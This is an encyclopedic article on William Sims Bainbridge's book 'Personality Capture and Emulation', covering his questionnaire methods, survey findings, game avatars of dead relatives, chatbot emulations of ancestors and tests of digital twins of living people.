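# William Sims Bainbridge's "Personality Capture and Emulation" (2014)

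## What the book argues and where it came from

*Personality Capture and Emulation* (2014) is a book by the American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge about recording a human personality in enough detail that a machine could later act as that person would. Springer published it in its Human–Computer Interaction Series, as an e-book on 12 November 2013 and in hardcover on 27 November, with a 2014 copyright date. It has 213 pages.

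Bainbridge, born in 1940, wrote a Harvard doctorate on the social history of spaceflight and became best known for studying new religious movements. From 1992 to 2023 he managed research programmes at the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the US, first in sociology and later in human-centred computing. The book reflects both sides of that career, applying survey methods to the hope of surviving death, which people have more often looked to religion to fulfil.

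The book has eight chapters: "Background", "Massive Questionnaires", "Mobile and Ubiquitous Capture", "Recommender Systems" (programs that suggest films or products from a user's past ratings), "Cognitive Abilities", "Autobiographical Memories", "Text Analysis" and "Virtual Worlds". It also has a glossary and an appendix on ten programs for capturing and analysing personality. Six of the chapter titles name something to record or a way of recording it. None of the eight contains the word "emulation", because of the order in which Bainbridge wanted the work done.

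Personality capture means recording enough about a person's mind and behaviour to simulate that person later. A personality emulation is a computer system, robot or simulated character that acts as the captured person would. Fidelity is how closely a record or an emulation matches the real person. A record and the emulation based on it can differ in fidelity, since a thorough archive might drive a crude chatbot, and a lifelike animated face might be based on very little information about the person. A virtual world is a persistent simulated place, often an online game, in which people act through characters. Bainbridge (2023) wrote in *Consciousness and Culture* that virtual worlds can record fine details of a person's behaviour by means that also help with emulating it later.

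### The case for recording first

Seven years before the book came out, Bainbridge (2006) set out the reasoning in an essay, "Strategies for Personality Transfer". It starts from the tools psychologists and sociologists already use to describe individuals. Questionnaires can record beliefs and values, timed tests can measure memory, cameras can capture gestures, and people can write down episodes from their own lives. Bainbridge granted that the technology of 2006 could not produce a complete behavioural record, but he thought a combination of methods could already capture "core personality at an acceptable level of fidelity", at a price middle-class people in rich countries could afford.

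Emulation was in a worse state. Bainbridge called the knowledge of how to do it "still rather primitive". He took this as good news, because records can outlast the people they describe. Researchers could begin at once by recording people who were likely to die soon, and work out how to re-animate them later.

Bainbridge therefore recommended starting with a low-fidelity record, especially for the elderly, and adding detail as technology and money allowed. A young, healthy person could archive whatever current methods captured reliably, then return at intervals through life as the methods improved. He imagined a Center for Personality Transfer that would manage this process. A client would spend several days there while technicians gave tests and questionnaires and observed the client's behaviour under varied conditions. The client would then answer more questionnaires at home for months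 and return for a yearly visit, rather like a medical check-up. The Center would keep several secure copies of the archive.

Bainbridge knew that the recording sounded laborious. He considered the labour an ethical advantage, since the rich could not simply buy a much better archive, and he expected some clients to enjoy the process and learn about themselves. He also hoped that much of the recording would take no extra effort. He pointed to wearable computers, then under development at the universities of Washington and Michigan, that learned a user's habits to help plan journeys and schedules, and so built up a partial record of the user.

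### Recording behaviour or preserving the brain

Bainbridge called this the behavioural approach and contrasted it with a "neuro-structural" one, which would map the connections between a brain's neurons and then either run a copy in a computer or use the map as a template for growing a replacement. He thought a sufficiently fine scan might destroy the brain, and that harmless methods such as magnetic resonance imaging might never be fine enough. He also suspected, "without complete confidence", that nobody could work out what any one connection means without modelling all the others at once. If that is right, a partial map could not be used to emulate anyone. The method would produce no results for decades, but once mature it might copy a brain perfectly.

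Gaps do less harm to behavioural records, since the answered half of a questionnaire is still usable. The essay *Digital Immortality* makes much the same distinction between direct uploading, by brain scan, and indirect uploading, in which a future AI reconstructs a personality from the traces it left. Like Bainbridge, it treats the matter as urgent, because direct uploading is impossible at present and many people now alive will die before it arrives.

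Another option, though, is to preserve the brain now and let others scan it later. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* argues for this with some passion. It imagines grandchildren a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents died when they could already store the precise brain circuitry that held "all memories, skills, and personality". This too is a plan to record first and revive later, so Bainbridge's urgency gives no reason to prefer questionnaires. A large advantage of preserving the brain is that nobody has to decide in advance which facts about the person matter. If the circuitry does hold the personality, later scientists can re-examine it with better instruments as often as they like, whereas a questionnaire preserves only the answers to questions someone thought to ask.

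A lot depends on that "if". *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the state of the brain's network in terms of ion concentrations, chemical changes to proteins and the density of receptors, among other things. A preservation method might keep some of these and lose others, so people who preserve brains are also guessing what an emulator will need. And they get nothing in the meantime, whereas a family can read a behavioural archive the week after the funeral. A person with enough money and patience could use both methods.

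### What an early record may leave out

The plan works only if the record contains what the emulator will need, and in 2006 nobody knew what that was. This is the weakest step in the argument, and some of Bainbridge's own advice shows why.

Bainbridge wanted cost-benefit analysis to guide the choice of methods. Questionnaires were cheap and well developed, so he thought the archivist should use plenty of them. He thought relatively short video clips would be enough to copy a person's posture, gestures and expressions for an avatar, since nobody yet knew how to extract subtler information. This advice is close to backwards for an archive, because a recording's value depends on what later software can extract from it, though it was sensible for someone who had to analyse the data in 2006. Hours of rambling conversation would have looked like poor data at the time. By January 2025, Stanford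 HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* was describing simulations that researchers had made from interviews and a large language model. Somebody who had followed the 2006 plan would have had written memories and a great many numerical ratings to give such a system.

The same difficulty affects his advice to record the "core" of a personality before its periphery. Bainbridge warned against concentrating on characteristics that all humans share, since these miss what makes someone an individual, and suggested adding the person's central beliefs and distinctive skills. This is reasonable, but the archivist still has to guess which beliefs are central.

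Bainbridge proposed working in a loop: capture one aspect of a personality, emulate it, evaluate the emulation, and use the results to improve the capture. He took the method from user-centred design, in which designers build a rough version of a product, watch people use it and build it again. The method suits a living subject. If an emulation of a woman's sense of humour doesn't amuse her friends, for example, the archivist can go back and ask her about fifty more jokes.

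Once the person recorded has died, her friends can still judge the emulation and find it wanting, but she can't supply new answers. Each pass through the loop also needs a working emulator, and the reason for recording first was that emulators lagged behind. The old and the ill, for whom recording is most urgent, may therefore die before anyone completes a single pass.

Survivors can fill in some of what is missing, though perhaps less than one would hope. In 2023 Bainbridge posted two frames from a 1954 home movie to a nostalgia group on Facebook. They showed his sister standing waist-deep in hurricane floodwater, eleven years before she died in a fire. Nearly all the replies he quotes are about the hurricane. They describe a family rowing down Shore Road, and a father and child watching the boats sink. A woman who had been his sister's friend since infancy wrote "Memories for me." Bainbridge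 offers the exchange as an example of one person's memories coming partly back to life in the minds of others. It is rather moving as such an example, but it added nothing to the record of his sister.

Work with living volunteers could still teach archivists which kinds of data matter, and people who die later would benefit. For those already dead, letters or old films may turn up, but the main source, the person, is gone. Better software might get more out of what they left. It might also fill the gaps with general knowledge about people of the same age, place and class, which would make the emulation more convincing but no more like them. So the publisher's phrase "progressively higher levels of fidelity" fits the technology better than any one dead person. Recording now is still reasonable, because it costs little and an incomplete archive is better than none. But there is good reason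 to keep raw material, such as long recordings and unedited letters, alongside the scored answers.

### Continued life or collective immortality

How much the gaps matter depends on what the archive is for. The publisher's description raises two possibilities, both as questions. One is that some technology might take over a personality when its owner dies, so that the individual's life goes on. The other is that people might learn to think of themselves as parts of a society and its culture, whose stored information would give them "collective immortality" after their individual deaths.

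Continued life requires an emulation that goes on acting as the dead person would, which leaves open whether it is that person. Collective immortality requires much less. A society preserves a store of memories, beliefs and skills to which each member has contributed. No part of that store has to behave like any particular person, so even an incomplete archive can serve. But libraries and family papers already provide a modest version of collective immortality, and many people who want to live forever would find it inadequate.

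Bainbridge did not choose firmly between the two. In *Consciousness and Culture* he observed that Latin is a dead language but much of Roman culture survives. He called for a lasting culture that preserves vast amounts of information about its members' memories, and in the same sentence he wanted those memories translated into artificial intelligence that could live outside the body.

Bainbridge had taken a more personal approach in his 2006 essay, where he argued that the right kind of survival depends on what people think they are. Those who identify with their values will want the living to have access to those values, which interviews and questionnaires can provide. Those who identify with their deeds will want a software agent or a robot to continue the same lines of action. He also allowed for believers who expect the soul to leap at death to whichever new home most resembles the old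 one. The weakest form of immortality on his list was being well remembered, which called for life stories, advice and expertise. Fidelity therefore has no single measure, since an excellent archive of someone's opinions could be nearly useless for continuing that person's work.

### Origins

Bainbridge traced his part in this work to *Experiments in Psychology* (1986), a small textbook with a disk of programs. One program repeated a classic experiment on short-term memory that Saul Sternberg had run at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Another was a two-player video game about how cooperation and hostility arise. Bainbridge also included software for writing, administering and analysing simple questionnaires, and extended these survey tools in two more textbooks, in 1989 and 1992. He credited the computer scientist Janet Kolodner with making the wider field respectable. Her 1983 program simulated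 the memories of two US secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie.

In the mid-1990s Bainbridge began using the World Wide Web to build questionnaires with thousands of items, and in 2003 he described the method in "Massive Questionnaires for Personality Capture", a paper in *Social Science Computer Review*. He calls these computer-administered questionnaires "massive questionnaires". Each is meant to describe one individual in detail, whereas an ordinary survey asks many people a few questions.

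The 2006 essay began as a lecture at a Vermont workshop held by Terasem, a movement led by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt that promotes preserving human minds through technology. Terasem uses "mindfile" to mean a personal archive kept for possible future emulation. In 2012 Rothblatt announced a mind-uploading experiment meant to last several decades. Psychologists would assess a person's recorded interactions, then interview software that drew on the same records, and compare the two.

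Terasem also gave Bainbridge a place to publish his larger hopes. The 2006 essay imagines captured personalities waking in robots, engineered organisms or information systems on distant planets. In the movement's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Bainbridge (2007) told readers that anyone who answered questions in the right software and beamed the data upward became "a colonist of the universe". Several of his papers on capture appeared in that journal, so part of the case for the idea was published by the movement that most wanted it to work. The 2003 paper, however, appeared in an ordinary social-science journal. Rothblatt's support also led the programmer Michael Clancy to turn one of Bainbridge's questionnaires into an Android app, and thousands of Americans answered it on their phones.

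## Evidence from questionnaires, tests, memories and texts

Most of the data Bainbridge has gathered for personality capture are answers to written questions. He has also worked on a smaller scale with film ratings, a memory test, written recollections and old family books. The main weakness of the data is that nearly all of it depends on what people report about themselves.

### Massive questionnaires

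A program called The Year 2100 is a good example of a massive questionnaire. Bainbridge (2006) built it from replies to Survey 2000, an online questionnaire he worked on with a team supported by the National Geographic Society. He asked respondents what the world would be like a century later and drew 2,000 distinct predictions from about 20,000 replies. The program presents these to one person, who rates each prediction on how good it would be and how likely it is.

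Nearly everyone would rate a cure for cancer as good, so that rating does little to distinguish one person from another. The second rating, which records whether the person expects a cure, is more informative. With both ratings, the program can measure someone's optimism separately in twenty areas of life. It can also list the predictions that the person rates as wonderful but improbable, which Bainbridge describes as that individual's utopia.

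Ten more modules use the same two-rating design for topics including beliefs, foods, possible actions and the connections between pairs of words. In the Self module, a person rates 1,600 adjectives for how good each quality is and again for how well it describes them, which records both their values and their self-image. The eleven modules contain 22,000 items, so completing them takes 44,000 ratings, or about 61 hours at five seconds each.

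ANNE, short for "ANalogies in Natural Emotions", is even larger. It lists 4,000 events, such as being unable to breathe or standing at the top of a very tall building. The person rates how strongly each event would arouse each of 20 emotions, including anger, boredom, lust, pride and shame, for a total of 80,000 ratings. The person then writes down 1,000 episodes from their own life and rates them in the same way, adding another 20,000. Because both sets use the same scales, a program could match a personal memory with the listed event that has the most similar ratings.

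Bainbridge listed 13 programs that would together take almost 150,000 measurements. ANNE, which he was still developing in 2006, accounts for two-thirds of those measurements.

The totals also overstate how much information the archive would contain. Almost anyone would rate suffocation high on fear and low on joy, so an archivist could guess those answers without asking. The useful answers are those that differ from what other people would say, or from what the person's own earlier answers would suggest. One could estimate how many such answers there are by hiding a tenth of someone's ratings and trying to predict them from the rest. Bainbridge asked how much information is enough, but he did not work out the point at which more information would add little.

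### The phone survey

The largest body of data comes from the much shorter questionnaire that Michael Clancy turned into an Android app. It used 100 phrases from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's version of the Big Five, a model that scores personality on five broad traits. Goldberg's five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect or imagination, with twenty phrases for each. Respondents rated every phrase twice from 1 to 8, first for how good it is to be like that and then for how well it described them.

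Bainbridge (2011) reported in *Ideal Personalities* that the app had 3,267 American respondents in its first few days. He used the same number in a 2012 paper, "Whole-Personality Emulation". By the time of *Consciousness and Culture* (Bainbridge, 2023), he had complete answers from 5,081 people, whose phones' locations confirmed that they were in the US.

This is an ordinary survey, with 200 answers from each of several thousand people. It is good evidence of how traits vary across a group, but it cannot show whether 44,000 answers from one person amount to a likeness of that person, which is the claim that matters for personality capture.

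Bainbridge analysed the answers with factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many questions. If people who say they make friends easily also tend to say they handle social situations well, both answers may reflect one underlying tendency. For each of the 4,950 pairs of phrases, the computer calculates a correlation, which runs from −1 (when one rating is high, the other is low) through 0 (no such pattern) to +1 (the ratings rise together). It then searches for a smaller set of dimensions that would produce roughly the same correlations.

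The analyst has to decide how many dimensions to keep. When Bainbridge kept five, he got essentially the Big Five. He then tried a common rule that keeps any dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more of the variation than an average question does. This gave 15 dimensions, close to the 16 that the psychologist Raymond Cattell had proposed in the 1940s. Of the five, extraversion changed the least. Bainbridge concluded that the Big Five are "only a starting point" for describing an individual in serious detail.

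The number 15 may be too high, because the eigenvalue rule tends to keep too many dimensions when a questionnaire is long. The result also depends on which questions are included. In 2011 Bainbridge applied the same rule to the "how good" ratings of only the 25 best-liked phrases and found four dimensions, two of them minor. He named the major ones the Genius Factor and Social Sympathy.

His conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Two people can have the same average on twenty conscientiousness phrases while answering most of them differently. An archive that kept only the five scores, or even 15, would lose those differences.

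The 2023 article includes figures for ten of the phrases. Four of them show the range:

| Phrase | Average "how good" | Average "describes me" | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love order and regularity | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| Find it difficult to get down to work | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Have a rich vocabulary | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Worry about things | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.19 |

For love of order, both averages are above 4.5, the middle of the scale, and the correlation of 0.54 means that people who value order tend to describe themselves as orderly. The link is fairly loose. Squaring 0.54 gives about 0.29, so either rating accounts statistically for less than a third of the variation in the other, and it is worth asking for both. Because nobody observed how orderly the respondents were, the correlation can't show whether orderly people come to admire order or people who admire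 order overrate their own orderliness.

Difficulty in getting down to work is supposed to indicate low conscientiousness, and love of order is supposed to indicate high conscientiousness. If the two phrases measured a single trait, people who claimed one should usually have denied the other, but the correlation between the two self-descriptions was only −0.13. Bainbridge suggested that the second phrase is mild and narrow, and that conscientiousness may not matter much to many people.

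### Biased answers and unobserved behaviour

He also raised the possibility that people's answers were biased. Some respondents, whom Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston named "yeasayers" in 1960, agree with almost anything. A yeasayer will claim both to love order and to put off work, which hides the opposition between the two. Others choose whatever answer sounds most respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Yeasaying alone can't explain the correlations in the table's last column, since it should raise them all by similar amounts, and they range from 0.13 to 0.64. But we can't tell from the data how much of any one correlation it explains.

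Bainbridge pointed out that such biases can count as measurements of the respondent. For some purposes, this is right. If a man agreed too readily with survey questions, a faithful emulation of him should too. But this doesn't help an archivist who wants to know whether the man was kind, because his high rating for kindness may reflect how he filled in forms.

Settling that takes evidence from outside the questionnaire, as Bainbridge has admitted. In 2006 he wrote that rating oneself on the Big Five arguably measures self-image, and that ratings by people who know the person well might be more objective. In 2023 he added that complete validity might require observing behaviour "in multiple real-world settings". The phone survey included neither ratings by acquaintances nor observations of behaviour.

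The sample was unusual as well. The highest-rated phrase in 2011 was "am quick to understand things", and Bainbridge remarked that people who had mastered Android apps so early had proved themselves quick. He acknowledged that they were not a random sample of humanity, and later suggested that they might represent an online transhumanist culture, whose members hope to use technology to overcome human limits, more than the places where they lived. The skew does not harm any one respondent's record, but it would mislead an archivist who used the sample as the baseline for deciding what was unusual about someone.

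### Tastes and recommender systems

Cultural tastes might distinguish people better than broad traits. Bainbridge compared the phone data with the 1993 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. In New England, 13.8% of people liked country and western music very much, compared with 41.9% in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee combined. Enthusiasm for gospel music differed by 20 percentage points between those four states and the Mountain states, while average ratings of the ten personality phrases differed by at most 4.4 points on a percentage version of the scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the share of enthusiasts usually varies more than an average rating. Still, it supports recording people's tastes as well as their personality traits.

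Recommender systems already collect such data. The 2023 article includes a small example that uses ratings Netflix released in 2006. Each record contains a customer number, a score from 1 to 5 and a date. Bainbridge took eight science-fiction films relevant to artificial minds and calculated how closely people's scores for one film correlated with their scores for another. Among the 14,195 people who had rated both *Star Wars* and the first *Star Trek* film, the correlation was 0.16. The highest correlation, 0.40, was between *Bicentennial Man* and *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which are both about robots that want to be human.

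People produce these ratings while choosing what to watch, so the record takes them almost no effort to create, and it remains after they die. Bainbridge observed that many of the science-fiction fans in the Netflix data must have died since. A score doesn't include the viewer's reason for it. Ratings of *The Matrix* correlated most strongly with those of *Johnny Mnemonic*, at 0.27, and he noted that this might only mean that people like Keanu Reeves, who starred in both. Written reviews would help explain the scores, and the Internet Movie Database had 2,557 of them for *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he checked.

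### Abilities, skills and habits

Tests have a clear advantage over ratings because they measure what people can do, whatever they believe about themselves. Bainbridge's test, STM, updates his 1986 program on short-term memory. The person holds a sequence of letters or numbers in mind and gives a response, which the program measures. A new sequence then appears, which he says clears out the old one. The full test takes 5,760 measurements, and he listed it as experimental in 2006.

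That is a lot of effort to measure one ability. Many people must have much the same short-term memory, so the result is more useful for emulating a person's limits than their identity. Those limits could still matter, because an accurate simulation of most grandfathers would sometimes forget a phone number.

Distinctive skills are harder to test for. Bainbridge, who holds certificates as a piano tuner, used tuning as an example. It takes a special way of hearing, manual dexterity and a system for working through more than 200 strings. Testing everybody for it would be absurd, but leaving it out of his own record would lose something important. He proposed a brief inventory of each person's unusual skills, followed by a closer study of each one. The existing model for such a study was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge. Engineers built these programs by interviewing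 specialists about every detail of their work, which is slow, and he wanted something more automatic.

Bainbridge advised recording long samples of a person's speech and writing as well as giving English tests, because a vocabulary score doesn't capture the person's voice.

Habits may be the hardest thing to measure by asking people questions, because people may not notice that they twirl their hair or always walk home by the same street. Bainbridge thought researchers might need to review the scattered literature and run pilot studies before they could measure habits. He imagined video games that would put a person in difficult situations and record what they did.

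### Memories

Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of memory that an archive might hold. An episodic memory is of a particular event, a semantic memory is of a fact, such as the meaning of a word, and a script is a familiar sequence of actions, like doing the laundry. As an example of an episodic memory, he recalled standing in a cafeteria line at Harvard while the psychologist Roger Brown told him about "flashbulb memories", unusually vivid memories of shocking events.

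Bainbridge's rule for recording episodes was to write one paragraph for each. A longer story probably contains several episodes, which should be recorded separately. The rule is partly meant to stop people from padding an episode with background explanation. He suggested carrying a pocket computer and writing memories down in idle moments.

Bainbridge considered such a collection better than a complete log in one respect, because it samples the events that matter to the person. He also noticed that people can often say within a few inches where something happened "but not know within a decade when". An archive of a thousand undated paragraphs would be poor evidence of how someone changed over a lifetime, unless letters or relatives supplied the dates. He recommended archiving whole families and their close friends together to show how their lives intertwine, and this might also help with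 dates.

ANNE's emotion ratings have a similar problem. A seventy-year-old who rates a childhood quarrel is recording either how it feels now or a guess about how it felt then. Bainbridge carefully refers to "the emotions that were probably involved".

A false memory belongs in a personality capture record, even though a historian would treat it as an error, because the person believed it and acted on it. An archive can therefore represent a person accurately while being wrong about the events of their life. Bainbridge quoted a related warning from the literary scholar Porter Abbott, who wrote in 1991 that autobiography tempts people to hide "life's inevitable lack of finish" and to present themselves as whole.

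By 2023 Bainbridge was thinking about how to prompt people for memories. Some prompts could be based on the Big Five, such as a request to describe a time when the person was very extraverted. Others could come from the General Social Survey's list of leisure activities. An online interview program would ask whether the person had attended a sports event in the past year. If so, the person would describe it in a paragraph to a page, and anyone who seemed engaged could add another memory of the same kind. Otherwise the program would move on to the next activity.

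The survey's figures suggest changing this plan so that the interviewer asks about the whole of a person's life, not just the past twelve months. In 1993, 76.7% of people aged 18 to 30 had taken part in a sport in the past year, but only 30.8% of those over 50 had. Gardening was the only listed activity that didn't decline with age. Questions limited to the past year would therefore get the least from older people, whose memories are the most urgent to record.

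### Texts

Writing can preserve memories that nobody thought to ask for. Bainbridge searched the books of his great-grandparents, Lucy and William Bainbridge, for episodes from their tour of Protestant missions in 1879 and 1880. Lucy described falling from a donkey outside the gate of Peking. An old woman fanned her, a man fetched medicine from a Buddhist priest, and Lucy wondered whether an American crowd would have done as much for a Chinese traveller. William, plainly pleased with himself, described getting into the Temple of Heaven after guards demanded large bribes. He left his wife and son with an attendant, piled up some stones, climbed the eighteen-foot wall and looked round the altar and temples alone.

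The two passages convey a difference in temperament that would be hard to recover from any number of ratings. But both writers wrote for publication and chose what to tell. Other people also decide what survives. William spent years on an enormous study of biblical place names and never found a publisher. *Revival of Social Intelligence* (Bainbridge, 2025) recounts that Lucy and their son destroyed the manuscript after his death. An archive built from the surviving books would show William as a confident traveller but include very little of the work that came to dominate his life.

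Texts are also more useful for capturing people who write a lot. The Bainbridges left shelves of books, but most families have nothing similar. For someone who has written only a few letters, questionnaires may be the better choice if the person is still alive to answer them. It is a separate question whether a program can use any of this material to answer as its author would.

### The questionnaires on LifeNaut

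*Survival as a Digital Ghost*, a philosophical paper that cites Bainbridge's 2003 article, describes the existing tools for personality capture as primitive and little used. Terasem has done the most to increase their use, by setting up two free websites, CyBeRev and LifeNaut, where people could build mindfiles. CyBeRev included Bainbridge's questionnaires.

In 2024 the developers Bruce Duncan and Matt Stevenson finished merging the two sites under the LifeNaut name. Ruben Novoa (2025), in *Mindfile and Mindware*, reports that the combined site has expanded versions of the questionnaires, adapted to its format. Stevenson and Bainbridge wrote about them in "New Mindfile Questionnaires at LifeNaut" (*Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, 2024).

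Lori Rhodes of Terasem told *New Scientist* in 2010 that answering all of CyBeRev's questions would take an hour a day for five years, or about 1,800 hours, according to an extract in IEET's *Martine Rothblatt’s Lifenaut Project Featured in New Scientist*. She added that the mindfile would become more accurate the further one went. Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of one of Terasem's organisations, thinks, from his own experience, that twenty minutes a day for five years can produce a strong mindfile. Those roughly 600 hours include a diary, photographs and videos as well as the questionnaires.

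Rhodes's claim is only partly convincing. More answers do record more of a person's opinions, but a man who misjudges his own temper will misjudge it for all 1,800 hours. Novoa's plan does more to address this problem, since he recommends short videos of everyday behaviour and contributions from friends, relatives and colleagues. Those contributions could include ratings by close acquaintances, which in 2006 Bainbridge thought were more objective. If the man's sister answered the Self questionnaire about him for an evening, her answers might well add more to his mindfile than his own next thousand.

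## Attempts to emulate real people in games and chatbots

Bainbridge has tried to emulate dead relatives as game characters and, more recently, as chatbots. Other researchers build digital twins of living people, which are language models that each receive one person's data and answer questions as that person. Because living people can answer the same questions, digital twins provide most of the evidence on how closely an emulation can match someone.

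### Relatives as game characters

Bainbridge uses the term "ancestor veneration avatar" for a game character modelled on a dead relative and played by a living person. In *Death and Transfiguration*, Bainbridge (2016) traced the idea to the online fantasy game World of Warcraft, where he based his first character on Aristotle. When he found that a priest would be useful for his research, he created Maxrohn, based on his dead uncle Max Rohn, an Episcopal priest and missionary.

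The most detailed case in that essay is Bainbridge's mother, Barbara Sims. She left Bryn Mawr College at about twenty, worked briefly at the American Museum of Natural History, then became a housewife and mother and gave up her plan to be an anthropologist. Bainbridge put her into *Oblivion*, a single-player game, partly because she had loved fantasy novels and partly because the game has a college, the Arcane University. To get in, her character had to complete missions for a guild. The character then read in a manual that the great mages had all needed years of hard work, and worried that she lacked the interest or the ability. She dropped out of the university and then quit the game.

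Bainbridge knew his mother's story and controlled the character based on her, deciding that she would worry and when she would leave. The resemblance to her life therefore came from his choices, not from her personality repeating itself. He played her again in *Star Wars: The Old Republic* and gave her the opposite career because he wanted a different ending. This time she finished her training as a Jedi and set off to explore the galaxy as an anthropologist.

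Bainbridge acknowledged that the method "requires the active effort of a living person", and he called the avatars the transhumanist equivalent of a religious ritual. He recommended them as a way to think about conflicts that the dead person never resolved. The Barbara Sims case suits that purpose quite well. He never learned why his mother changed her plans, though he suspected that her father's losses in the Depression had made college unaffordable. Playing her gave him a reason to return to the question.

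The player's contribution is even clearer in other cases. In *An Information Technology Surrogate for Religion*, Bainbridge (2014) describes playing eleven dead relatives in ten virtual worlds. He began with his great-uncle Ernest Wheeler. He had one clear memory of Wheeler, who had bounced him on his knee and pretended to drop him, and he filled in the rest from family papers and online searches. Because Wheeler had been a keen canoeist, Bainbridge reasoned that he would enjoy exploring a virtual wilderness, but could not tell whether he would enjoy virtual combat. Another avatar represents Bainbridge's great-aunt Cleora, who died in 1870 at the age of one, so almost everything that character does as an adventurer must come from the player.

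Most of these accounts fall outside the 2014 book on personality capture, whose last chapter is "Virtual Worlds". Maxrohn had appeared in *The Warcraft Civilization* (2010) and Cleora in *eGods* (2013). The book about the eleven relatives came out in November 2014, a year after the capture book, and the essay on Barbara Sims followed in 2016. In *Unraveling Religion*, Bainbridge called the avatars a line of research "parallel" to his work on capture. The same essay includes a character based on his sister, who plays the lute in a ten-player orchestra in *Lord of the Rings Online*. He wrote that if his sister had completed extensive questionnaires, artificial intelligence could have run her as one of the game's own characters, perhaps serving refreshments in the tavern. She had left no such record, so he had to play her himself.

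### What a game records about its players

Games also collect data about the living people who play them, without a questionnaire. With Terasem's support, Bainbridge (2008) was studying how much of a personality the World of Warcraft database captures automatically. An online archive called the Armory held four web pages on each of millions of characters, and researchers could download these pages and convert them into a spreadsheet. He described the study while it was under way, so his account shows that the data existed but not how well they describe the players.

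Bainbridge was also looking into software that would record an avatar's movements in *Second Life*, another virtual world, and play them back. He pointed out that such a recording misses what the player was thinking and why. It would also fall short of emulation because it can only repeat what the avatar did, and an emulation has to respond to things that never happened to the original person.

How a character looks seems to be a poor guide to the player. *Personality Impressions of World of Warcraft Players Based on Their Avatars: Consensus but No Accuracy* found that observers formed similar but wrong impressions of players from their avatars and usernames. The observers didn't have months of records of what the players had done, which might be more revealing. But those records would also need careful handling. The Armory's pages on Maxrohn, for example, would record Bainbridge pretending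 to be his uncle, and an archivist who didn't know that could easily attribute the behaviour to the wrong man, or to no one in particular.

### Chatbots given a dead person's writings

A language model can supply the emulated person's words, so the living person only has to ask questions. Bainbridge had imagined something like this in a short story for *Future Tense* in Communications of the ACM. The narrator simulates his grandfather, the surgeon William Seaman Bainbridge, from books, articles, letters, diaries and home movies. The simulated surgeon promptly takes charge. He insists he was using email in 1923, meaning telegrams, and orders the narrator to bring back his mother, Lucy.

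The real trials, which Bainbridge described in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), went less smoothly. He gave ChatGPT-4 the chapters of Lucy's autobiography about the family's world tour, told it to play Lucy and asked what her son had experienced. The reply mentioned camping on the Great Wall of China and "the broken lamp in Beirut". When Bainbridge asked what had broken the lamp and whether the family had managed to replace it, "Lucy" could not recall.

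The uploaded chapters contained the answers to both questions. The boys had gone outside to play, as Lucy had told them to, and their ball came through the window and smashed a lamp their landlady had lent them. A neighbour found a duplicate, and the landlady never knew. But the system was chatting from question-and-answer pairs it had made from the chapters. The pairs left out the ball and the duplicate, so the emulation failed.

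That fault is fairly easy to fix, since newer systems can process a long text whole. The reply's generic style is a bigger worry. "Lucy" called the tour "a transformative experience" full of "adventures and learning opportunities", whereas the real Lucy wrote about specific incidents, such as falling off a donkey outside Peking.

Bainbridge also questioned an emulation of Lucy's husband, the clergyman William Folwell Bainbridge, based on William's 546-line poem about weddings, published in 1874. Asked about his own marriage, "William" predicted that it would "grow stronger and more fulfilling over the years". The prediction seemed true for about a decade, but then the couple struggled and separated, and they lived apart for the last two decades of his life.

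The wrong forecast doesn't count much against the emulation, because the real William might well have made it in 1874. But a chatbot told only to play a Victorian minister would probably have said the same, so we can't tell whether the poem made any difference. Asking the same questions without uploading the poem would have been a useful check.

When emulating the surgeon, the chatbot omitted a mistaken belief that it should have reproduced. Bainbridge uploaded a 1930 article and asked "him" what causes psychosis. The answer included thyroid disease and infections such as typhoid, but not the surgeon's belief that slow passage of food through the intestine could cause mental illness and that an operation might relieve it. The article states this belief outright. Bainbridge suggested that the chatbot may have checked other sources and found that medicine had largely rejected the theory. That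 is possible, but the same chatbot had called the electric baths of Lucy's mother, another treatment that medicine abandoned, "groundbreaking". Another gap in the question-and-answer pairs would explain the omission just as well.

### Tests on living people

To test a digital twin, researchers collect data about a living person, hold back some of the person's answers, have the model predict them and count how often it is right. They also ask the person the same questions again about two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers. This retest gives a reasonable idea of how well a very good emulation could do.

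*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this kind, which the researchers have since rerun with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave the model a person's interview, survey answers or both, but withheld the answers it had to predict. They also removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

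On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, the share of exactly correct predictions was as follows:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
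| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale, with no knowledge of any individual. A more informative measure is how far the personal data move the prediction from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency. In the rerun, the interview covers half of that distance, and the interview and survey together cover two-thirds, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than 85% suggests.

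The combined record did best, which supports Bainbridge's advice to use several methods of capture. The results give less support to his preference for long records. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, equivalent to 24 minutes of talk, kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographic details. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy even less. How people spoke evidently mattered little for predicting survey answers, but it would matter a good deal to a family who wanted to hear their grandfather again.

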